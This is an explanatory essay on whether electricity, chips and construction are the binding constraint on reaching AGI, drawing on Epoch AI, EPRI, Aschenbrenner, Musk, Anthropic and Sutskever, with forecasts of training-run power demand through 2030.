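# Is physical infrastructure the binding constraint on reaching AGI?

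## What does it mean for something to be the binding constraint on AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The companies trying to build it have so far relied on ever more computing hardware. That hardware sits in data centers and needs electricity, which requires power plants, transmission lines, transformers and permission to connect to the grid. "Physical infrastructure" covers all of this, along with the industries that make the parts. Chips count separately because chip shortages and power shortages call for different remedies.

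Spending on AI chips and data centers was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 3% of US GDP, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields.

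Analysts disagree about whether that much electricity can arrive in time. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects supply to follow demand, because energy costs little compared with hardware and a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power. The two positions are hard to compare because a "constraint on AI" may delay construction, limit the size of a model or postpone AGI itself, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

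### From electricity to capability

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and the usual unit for a large data center is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The US Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024) equates it with half a Hoover Dam or 294 land-based wind turbines. Journalists tend to convert gigawatts into homes, but their conversions differ widely. *US AI boom faces electric shock* (Bousso, 2026) counts up to 850,000 homes per gigawatt, while *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) equates the 1.2 GW of Stargate Abilene with only 313,000. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts on average, which roughly matches Bousso's figure. Gillett's figure implies nearly 4 kilowatts per home, which is closer to a home's peak demand.

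Only part of the electricity that enters a data center reaches the chips. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation facility power is about 1.4 times IT power. Network switches and management machines add 14% to the servers' draw, and other server components add 53% to the draw of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. Together, these factors make facility power 2.44 times GPU power, so a campus with 1 GW of facility power has about 710 MW for IT equipment, including about 410 MW for the GPUs. The estimate rests largely on the specifications of one Nvidia system, and real sites vary, particularly in how they cool. Comparisons of two "one-gigawatt" projects can still be wrong by 40% if one developer reports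 facility power and the other reports IT power.

Chips use this power to perform calculations. The amount of calculation is called compute, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation per second.

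The amount of compute that a gigawatt supports grows as chips improve. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had about 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Power roughly tripled each year while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, so the power needed per H100 equivalent fell from about 1,900 watts to 1,100. The exact numbers depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips OpenAI had installed, but newer chips clearly do more work per watt.

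AI companies use compute for training models, for experiments that test research ideas before a large training run, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference and half to research and development (R&D), which includes both training and experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the run that produces the released model made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures are shares of dollars spent. The final run's share of actual calculations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. A company short of power could therefore protect its largest training run for some time by cutting experiments or serving fewer users, though either cut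 would have drawbacks.

The last link, from compute to capability, is empirical. Researchers describe it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They stress that the pattern may break down beyond the range tested so far, and that it predicts technical error rather than usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

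### Effective compute

Better methods can substitute for more hardware. If a new technique matches last year's result with a third of the compute, a lab that adopts it is in much the same position as if it had tripled its chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* sets out this definition in detail.

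Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold in one year and 144-fold in two. If a power shortage cut hardware growth to twofold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and the 144-fold gain would take about 2.8 years. With no hardware growth at all, it would take about 4.5 years. These rates are hypothetical but roughly in line with published estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and efficiency between twofold and sixfold.

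The 2.8-year estimate assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on hardware. But some techniques save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, as Epoch AI points out, so part of the measured efficiency gain appears only because runs have grown. Researchers also need compute to find new techniques. A hardware shortage would therefore probably slow efficiency gains too, making the wait longer than 2.8 years.

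### When a constraint binds

Suppose a bakery has an oven that can bake 40 loaves an hour, staff who can shape 60, and enough flour for 100. It makes 40 loaves an hour. Even a slightly larger oven would increase output, but more staff or flour would not, so the oven is the binding constraint. Once the oven can bake 60 loaves an hour, the staff become the constraint, and adding more oven capacity would not increase output.

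Economists measure how much a limited resource constrains a result by its shadow price, which is the amount by which the best achievable result improves when one more unit becomes available. Tovey's *Linear Optimization and Duality* (2020) describes it as what you would be willing to pay for that unit. In the example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2. A resource in surplus has a shadow price of zero. The shadow price applies only to small changes, as the oven example shows.

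In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) applied the same idea to poor countries working through long lists of economic reforms. They advised governments to look for the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most, and warned that it need not be the most obvious one. For example, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost no harm in a country where firms see nothing worth investing in.

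The hardware side of AI behaves much like the bakery, since a chip without power calculates nothing and neither does power without a chip. In symbols,

compute per second = *s* × the smaller of *N* and *P*/*w*

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the speed of each, *P* the facility power and *w* the facility power that each chip needs. Take a company with a million chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each, and 1.2 GW to run them. It can switch on 800,000. One more megawatt would bring about 670 idle chips to life, and one more chip would join the pile. Once the company has 1.5 GW, the position reverses.

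Algorithms, by contrast, multiply whatever compute is available, so a better algorithm helps a company whether or not it is short of power. Strictly speaking, then, neither hardware nor algorithms is a bottleneck, and the question is which offers more progress for the same effort. Power can therefore be the binding constraint on compute without being the binding constraint on AGI, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

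Whether an input is the binding constraint depends on how much of it is available compared with how much AI needs, so the slowest-growing input isn't necessarily the constraint. A Stanford University course page lists yearly growth of 45% for chip production, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that energy is the binding constraint and that usable compute grows by 15% a year. But AI used only a few percent of American electricity in mid-2026, by Ostrovsky's account, so it can grow much faster than the power system by using a larger share of the electricity. Each generation of chips also needs less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

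Something can be the main driver of progress without being the binding constraint. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that over ten years compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, while better algorithms contributed a little over four. Compute was therefore the larger driver, accounting for about three fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the estimate doesn't show what kept compute from growing faster, which could have been budgets, chip output or power. Even if scaling compute produces most progress, showing that power supply sets the pace requires separate evidence.

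### Limits on the level and limits on growth

Some limits cap how much compute can exist in total or at one site. For instance, the largest US power plant generates around 7 GW, so a data center that relied on a single plant could not draw more than that. Other limits affect how fast total compute can grow, such as how many gigawatts utilities and builders can add in a year.

If the compute that can be added each year is capped, total compute keeps rising but its growth rate falls. A company that has 100 units and can add only 100 a year has 200 after one year, 300 after two and 400 after three, so its annual growth drops from 100% to 50% to 33%. Epoch AI similarly argues that flat spending would keep increasing the stock of compute for years, so a slowdown is no reason to expect a "wall". A milder slowdown has already happened. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*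 in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The date of AGI depends heavily on how fast compute grows, because scaling laws relate gains to multiples of compute rather than fixed amounts. The next tenfold increase takes about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year, but 40 months if it only doubles each year.

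### Three claims about infrastructure

People who call infrastructure the bottleneck may be making any of these claims:

1. Infrastructure delays data centers now.
2. Infrastructure will cap the largest training runs by about 2030.
3. Infrastructure will decide when AGI arrives.

Hardly anyone disputes that delays exist. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that the US grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Gillett says more specifically that America has the electricity, but the difficulty is getting it to the data centers. Even Ostrovsky, who doubts a lasting shortage is coming, accepts that a lack of grid connections has delayed companies.

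Such delays need not slow the growth of compute. If every data center opened six months late while compute grew fourfold a year, the world would have half the compute it would otherwise have had at any given moment, but compute would still grow fourfold a year, and each record-breaking training run would take place six months later than planned. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer. The leading laboratories can also expand by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies that together hold a 20% share and grow a third faster than the world total double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five, after which they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Developers might also spread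 one training run over several sites so that no single power supply limits it. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that energy would probably not stop compute from scaling before the end of the decade, but were much less certain about the years after that.

Even if the size of training runs is capped around 2030, the cap alone would not determine when AGI arrives. Developers might reach AGI before then, or afterwards through better algorithms and more experiments at the same scale. AGI might also depend on an idea nobody has had yet, in which case more power would help only to the extent that it helped someone find that idea. Or a chip shortage might have capped training runs at the same size, in which case more power alone would not have made larger runs possible.

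Infrastructure could also determine when AGI arrives even if it doesn't limit training runs in 2030. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, expects electricity to run short in the decade after 2030, when another tenfold increase in American AI data centers would take more electricity than all US customers now buy. If AGI is still some way off by then, power could matter enormously, even if today's delays prove minor.

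How far off AGI is, and so how much time infrastructure limits have to slow it, depends partly on how AGI is defined. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the OECD's scenarios for 2030. In one, AI systems work as expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer under high-level human direction. In a more advanced one, they match or surpass people across cognitive work and learn new skills on the job, but still lag in most physical tasks. If the expert collaborators count as AGI, it can be expected sooner, with less time for a power shortage to delay it. If AGI must also do skilled work with robots, it will probably take longer, and the limits of the 2030s are more likely to bind. Infrastructure matters even more if AI must actually be doing most of the world's work, rather than just be able to, because a company can demonstrate an ability with a few running copies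 of a model but would need a great many copies, and the power to run them, to do the work of a whole economy.

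## Why do some people expect construction, and others research, to set the date of AGI?

The argument that construction will set the date of AGI has three premises. The first is that developers will reach AGI by using much more compute in roughly the way they use it now. The second is that this compute will need very large amounts of electricity, much of it at a few sites. The third is that the electricity will take longer to arrive than the money, the chips or the research. If all three are true, the date of AGI depends on when the electricity becomes available. Several well-placed people have made versions of this argument since 2024, though a close reading shows that most claim less than this.

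### The case for construction

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He based this on three trends: training compute, which was growing by half an order of magnitude (a little over threefold) a year; algorithmic efficiency, which was growing about as fast; and what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. In the chapter on infrastructure, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extended the compute trend to 2030 and estimated the cost and power draw of the largest training cluster.

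| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

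These figures were rough estimates, and the power column is based on one kilowatt per H100 equivalent in every year, with no gain in efficiency. Aschenbrenner expected that if chips suddenly did much more work per watt, companies would run more compute on the same power.

He didn't think money was the obstacle. A buyer might wait a year for GPUs, but power, land, permits and buildings took much longer. The power system had little spare capacity, long-term contracts usually tied it up, and a new nuclear plant would take a decade. He concluded that power had already become "the binding constraint" for the clusters of 2026 and 2028.

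In the same chapter, however, Aschenbrenner thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, which is no bigger than the table's 2028 cluster. The 100 GW cluster projected for 2030 was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected. So on his account, developers might still reach AGI on schedule even if they never built the 2030 cluster.

He also thought the United States could solve the power problem quickly with natural gas. About 1,200 new wells would supply a 100 GW cluster, and 40 rigs, the number already working in the Marcellus shale around Pennsylvania, could drill them in under a year. Turbines would be harder to get, but he estimated that the plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He saw regulation and corporate climate pledges as the obstacles, which makes his binding constraint largely political.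 He asked for exemptions from environmental review, federal control of transmission permits and access to federal land.

Aschenbrenner later invested on this thesis. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, found about $5.5 billion of US stocks in his fund's filings. The largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity, and others included Bitcoin miners whose sites already had large power supplies. The fund later grew to $45 billion, borrowing heavily to make concentrated bets on memory chips and data centers. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it nearly collapsed in July 2026, losing 67% in a month, after traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would be profitable. The loss is weak evidence about whether power is the bottleneck,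 since power can be scarce even when shares in the companies that supply it are overpriced. But it does illustrate that the buildout depends on investors continuing to fund it.

Elon Musk made a simpler argument on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in February 2026. He told John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel that chip output was growing "pretty much exponentially", while electricity output everywhere outside China was nearly flat. He expected chips for large clusters to start piling up unused towards the end of 2026. Readers can check this prediction against chip prices and idle stock.

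When Collison asked why AI companies couldn't just build their own power plants, Musk replied that they could if they found the turbines, but manufacturers had sold out through 2030. He traced the shortage to the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast and which arrive 12 to 18 months after all the other parts. Solar power doesn't need turbines, but he said that American tariffs on imported panels were several hundred percent and that permits for the land were hard to get. A company that relies on the grid instead has to wait a year just for the utility to study its request.

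Musk also thinks newcomers underestimate how much generating capacity they need. By his figures, cooling on the hottest day adds 40% to the equipment's draw, and spare capacity to cover maintenance adds another 20–25%. A site that makes all its own power would therefore need about 1.7 GW of generators for each gigawatt of IT power.

Flat electricity output isn't enough to predict when there will be more chips than power to run them, because AI can take a larger share of the existing supply, and Musk's own figures suggest there is spare capacity. He said that American plants can produce over 1,000 GW at peak while the country uses about 500 GW on average, so Tesla's cars and robots could charge at night without new plants. But he thinks steady power in huge amounts at a single site is scarce.

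Musk has faced the problem himself and has products to sell as solutions. His AI company, xAI, had trouble getting permits in Tennessee and built a gas plant a few miles away in Mississippi. Tesla and SpaceX both aim to make 100 GW of solar cells a year, and SpaceX would launch the orbital data centers, which he expects to be the cheapest place to put AI within three years.

Maryam Cope's CSIS paper on "Watt's Law" starts with the history of chips. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage of transistors as they shrank them, so chips did more work without running much hotter. When that stopped, the industry turned to running many chips in parallel, and electricity began to matter more. Under the proposed law, AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per joule of energy.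 Cope concludes that "power supply, not silicon" now limits how quickly new AI compute can start operating.

The formula can't support that conclusion, because any machine's output equals the power it uses multiplied by its output per unit of power, whatever limits that output. AI output also equals the number of chips multiplied by the output of each, but that doesn't show that chips are the constraint. Cope's more direct evidence is that in 2024 ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, warned that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability". ASML was describing what might happen if the industry failed to deal with cost and power, and it sells equipment for making more efficient chips. Cope wants the federal government to set up an emergency task force on energy for AI. CSIS funded the paper from general support, without a direct sponsor.

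Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated future power demand in *Build AI in America* (2025). It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American companies doing the same, frontier training would need 20–25 GW. Serving users would probably take at least as much again, so Anthropic said the United States should prepare for at least 50 GW of AI capacity by 2028. Two outside forecasts that it cites put world demand in that year at roughly 80 GW and 117 GW, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use.

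Anthropic then worked backwards from 2028. A gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so one needed by 2028 would need its approvals by 2026. But new power plants typically wait four to six years for permission to connect to the grid, and new transmission projects have taken over ten years on average. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Anthropic asked the executive branch to lease federal land for data centers and to review their environmental effects before anyone has chosen a site. It also wanted federal officials to approve some transmission lines in place of state regulators and, as a last resort, to order utilities to connect projects that are critical to national security.

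These reforms would benefit Anthropic, which needs the power. Its argument is also mainly about where companies will build frontier AI. Anthropic warned that shortages might start to limit AI work in the United States by 2028, but that would not necessarily delay AGI if companies can train their models abroad. Aschenbrenner also feared that without deregulation the clusters would go to the Middle East. The date of AGI depends on how fast companies can build in the quickest country open to them. American delays therefore make the global constraint look tighter than it is, unless security rules or politics keep the data centers in the United States.

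### Power can be bought

Ostrovsky's view that companies able to pay for chips can pay for power assumes that money can shorten the wait for power. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, explains how it could. It puts power generation at only about 7% of a data center's cost, and chips at 60–70%. Chips lose their value within about three years, so every month without power is expensive. A developer could pay double for generation, adding 7% to the project's cost, and still come out ahead if the power arrived early enough.

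The extra money would be very large by the suppliers' standards. The three largest turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from about 100 GW of turbines, and were investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid twice as much for those turbines, the additional $100 billion would cover 20 years of investment at that rate. Turbine makers have hesitated to expand because they did so in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to surge, and the collapse that followed almost bankrupted them. On this view, customers have to wait for turbines because manufacturers are cautious, and they can overcome that caution by guaranteeing the manufacturers' profits.

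When Patel suggested to Musk that turbine companies could make more turbines, Musk replied that they had sold out through 2030. But manufacturers with full order books might still be able to add factories quickly if customers paid for them. Musk's example of chips is better evidence that money can't always speed up construction. When his hosts on *Cheeky Pint* asked why he didn't pay the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in advance to build more factories, he said he had offered to, and that TSMC was already building as fast as it could. When a supplier can't expand any faster, paying more mostly affects who gets the output.

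Labor may also be harder to expand than equipment. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that 100 GW would require about 417,000 workers, scaling up from Stargate Abilene's workforce of over 5,000 for 1.2 GW. The United States has about 8 million construction workers, but only 800,000 electricians. Patel and his co-author expect high pay to attract enough people for the next few years, but say they have no firm conclusions.

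### Chips as the tighter limit

Others, including Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expect chip production to be a tighter limit than power. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who emphasize power, including Musk, who said that a new chip factory needs about five years to reach high-volume production and that memory was his biggest concern. He expected chips to become the limiting factor as soon as orbital data centers ended the power shortage.

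Aschenbrenner's estimates of total AI demand also suggest that chips are a tighter constraint than electricity. He calculated that by 2028, AI worldwide would use electricity equal to about 20% of American production, but about as many advanced chips as TSMC could then make. By 2030, it would need the equivalent of all American electricity and four times TSMC's capacity.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless ranked power as the bigger problem. AI chips probably took up less than 10% of TSMC's advanced production in 2024, so much more of it could shift to AI from phones and other products. He also noted that GPUs took about a year to arrive, while power took much longer. But this compares chips from existing factories with electricity from new plants. Once AI has taken over most of the existing chip production, growth will depend on new factories. If Musk is right that a new chip factory takes five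 years, that is longer than the two years for a gas plant in Aschenbrenner's plan.

Money might loosen this limit as well. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have covered everything TSMC invested in the previous three years.

### New ideas before more hardware

Ilya Sutskever doubts that more compute will be enough. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company with no product on the market. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that from about 2020 to 2025 developers had relied on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Adding data and compute made models better at nearly everything, which gave companies a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of data is finite, and he didn't believe that another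 hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do.

Sutskever's main reason is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", so less of what they learn carries over to new situations. He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but is likely to have a worse career than a student who does well after only 100. He also cited AI researcher Yann LeCun's observation that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Driving relies on vision, which evolved over a very long time, so Sutskever finds mathematics and programming more telling. Evolution can't have prepared people for either, yet they learn both from far less data than a model needs. He infers that people have a better method of learning, which AI researchers have yet to reproduce. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter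 out", and expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

If he is right, more power would bring AGI closer mainly by helping researchers find that method, and he thinks they need less hardware for this than the largest companies own. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, used two GPUs. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would recognize the next one among 50 ideas without a big laboratory's compute. Sutskever accepted this history but answered that his rivals use much of their compute to serve users and divide the rest among many projects, so SSI had enough to prove its ideas. This view suits his interests, since he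 heads a company with less hardware than its competitors. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that companies like OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

Three days after the interview, Sutskever narrowed his claim. He wrote that scaling would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). SSI has since sought more hardware. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in the company and gave it access to a new computing platform, which should increase its capacity to train models tenfold, as Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up. By late August it had raised $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported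 that a first product might be near. This is consistent with Sutskever's view, which he had always held, that the best systems benefit from more compute. But it suggests that scaling up a new idea will require the same scarce chips and power as existing methods.

Models kept improving through 2026, which fits Sutskever's narrower claim better than his talk of methods petering out. But the improvement has been uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard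 problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

This is the unevenness that Sutskever described, but scaling might still remove it. The rejected papers are early results from one project, and Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the test with better models. Mowshowitz had thought models no longer had the trouble he saw in Astra. Its return suggests a fault in how OpenAI trained this model more than a limit of current methods.

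### Institutions and the pace of AI's effects

Kapoor and colleagues focus less on when AGI arrives than on what happens afterwards. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had already likened AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their 2026 essay with Bommasani also announces a nonprofit, STABL, that will study such bottlenecks.

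This view is compatible with every position above, because a hospital that refuses to use a model doesn't make the model less capable. But under the stricter definition, which requires AI to be doing most of the world's work, institutions could delay AGI by years after the power and algorithms are ready.

Institutions may also affect when the ability itself arrives. Much of what Musk and Anthropic complain about is institutional delay, such as waiting for permits, utility studies and state approvals. Slow adoption would also leave AI companies with less revenue to spend on data centers. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a footnote that revenue could plausibly lag because businesses need to do a lot of tedious work to fit pre-AGI models into their operations.

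### The premises in dispute

The construction argument fails if any one of its premises is false, so its critics don't need to agree with each other. They and its supporters disagree about these points:

1. Whether current methods, steadily improved and given more compute, will lead to AGI. Anthropic says that capability still grows predictably with compute, while Sutskever thinks that AI needs a different way of learning.
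2. How much compute AGI needs. If Aschenbrenner's $100 billion cluster is enough, developers may get there before the largest power shortages begin.
3. Whether the compute must be in one place. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that developers trained the largest models mainly within single data centers. Aschenbrenner noted that finding power would be much easier if they could spread the work over 100 locations.
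4. Whether money can shorten the wait for power. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author think that higher prices would persuade suppliers to expand, while Musk thinks that a few specialized parts will hold up everyone for years.
5. Whether new power takes longer to arrive than new chips. The answer may change over time, because AI can take over existing chip production only once.

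## How much electricity will frontier AI need by 2030 and after?

By 2030 the largest AI training run will need 4–16 GW of electricity if recent trends continue, and AI data centers in the United States will need 50–100 GW in total. These forecasts estimate how much power developers would use if nothing constrained them, so they show how much companies would have to secure but not whether there will be a shortage.

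Whether the power must be delivered to one site also matters. A country with plenty of electricity may have no site that can take 5 GW, and a company with such a site may still lack the power to serve its users. Forecasts for the largest training run, the largest site and the total fleet of AI chips are therefore not interchangeable.

### From FLOP to gigawatts

Forecasters usually begin with growth in training compute, then allow for two trends that hold power down. Chips do more calculation per unit of energy each year, and longer training runs spread the same work over more time. This gives

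growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, produced *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI. The white paper reports that training compute for leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If chips become 40% more efficient and training runs become 15% longer each year, the power needed for a training run grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year.

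Similar arithmetic gives the power for one run. Take a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 500 times what xAI used to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. At 4.2-fold a year, developers would reach that size in 2029. Suppose one of them wanted to finish in 120 days using H100s:

1. There are about 10.4 million seconds in 120 days, so the chips together must perform 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second.
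2. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at best. In a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 48 million chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they need about 67 GW.

That is more than half of the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025, by Ostrovsky's figures. But developers will have much better chips by 2030. Efficiency gains of 40% a year from 2023, when the H100 was new, multiply efficiency by 10.5 over those seven years and reduce the requirement to about 6 GW.

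The power needed depends heavily on how fast chips improve. The 40% rate applies to the leading AI chips. For a broader set of machine learning chips, Epoch AI found gains of only 26% a year. At that rate, the same run would need 13 GW. Run length matters just as much, since spreading the run over 240 days would halve the power needed.

In 2024 Epoch AI also estimated 6 GW, by scaling up from a real training run. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW, and a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected a fourfold gain from better chips, a twofold gain from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and a threefold reduction in power from longer runs. Together these cut the increase in power from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold. The match with the H100 calculation is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed a smaller gain from chips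 and a run of about 216 days.

Neither calculation allows for better algorithms. So far, developers have used the compute saved by better algorithms to train better models, and have kept increasing the size of their training runs. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models with about a tenth of the compute of similar American ones, and many people wondered whether demand for hardware would fall. EPRI saw little evidence that more compute eventually stops helping, but if it does, better algorithms would bring that point closer and these forecasts would be too high.

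### The four limits that Epoch AI compared in 2024

The 6 GW estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. The study estimated how large training runs could become by 2030 under each of the limits set by power, chips, data and latency.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
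|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

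Latency limits training because a model must finish processing one batch of data before it can learn from the next, and larger models take longer to process each batch. Developers can make the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size this helps little. The data estimate starts from about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web and adds images, video and audio, which might triple the supply.

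Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips.

This order was only a best guess because the ranges overlap so much. For its power estimate, Epoch AI assumed that American data centers would grow by about 15% a year, from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 GW. Epoch AI called its growth figure "arguably conservative" and said a developer who paid for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more power.

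Later forecasts of American AI capacity in 2030 are well above 30 GW, which weakens the case for ranking power first. Epoch AI's own researchers have also changed their view. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

### The largest training run

The power used for the largest training runs grew 2.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2025. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW, and the one that trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 had a peak capacity of around 150 MW. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that power for the largest run would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

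Growth in power demand might speed up because training runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate. Many already last more than 100 days, and a developer who trains for a year risks releasing a model built with outdated methods. Epoch AI and EPRI therefore expected run length to grow by only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%. To keep compute growing as fast, developers would have to build bigger clusters. Epoch AI acknowledged that they might instead accept slower growth in compute, which would make the lower end of the range more likely. It also warned that it had not modeled power supply in detail and that the upper end might not be feasible by 2030.

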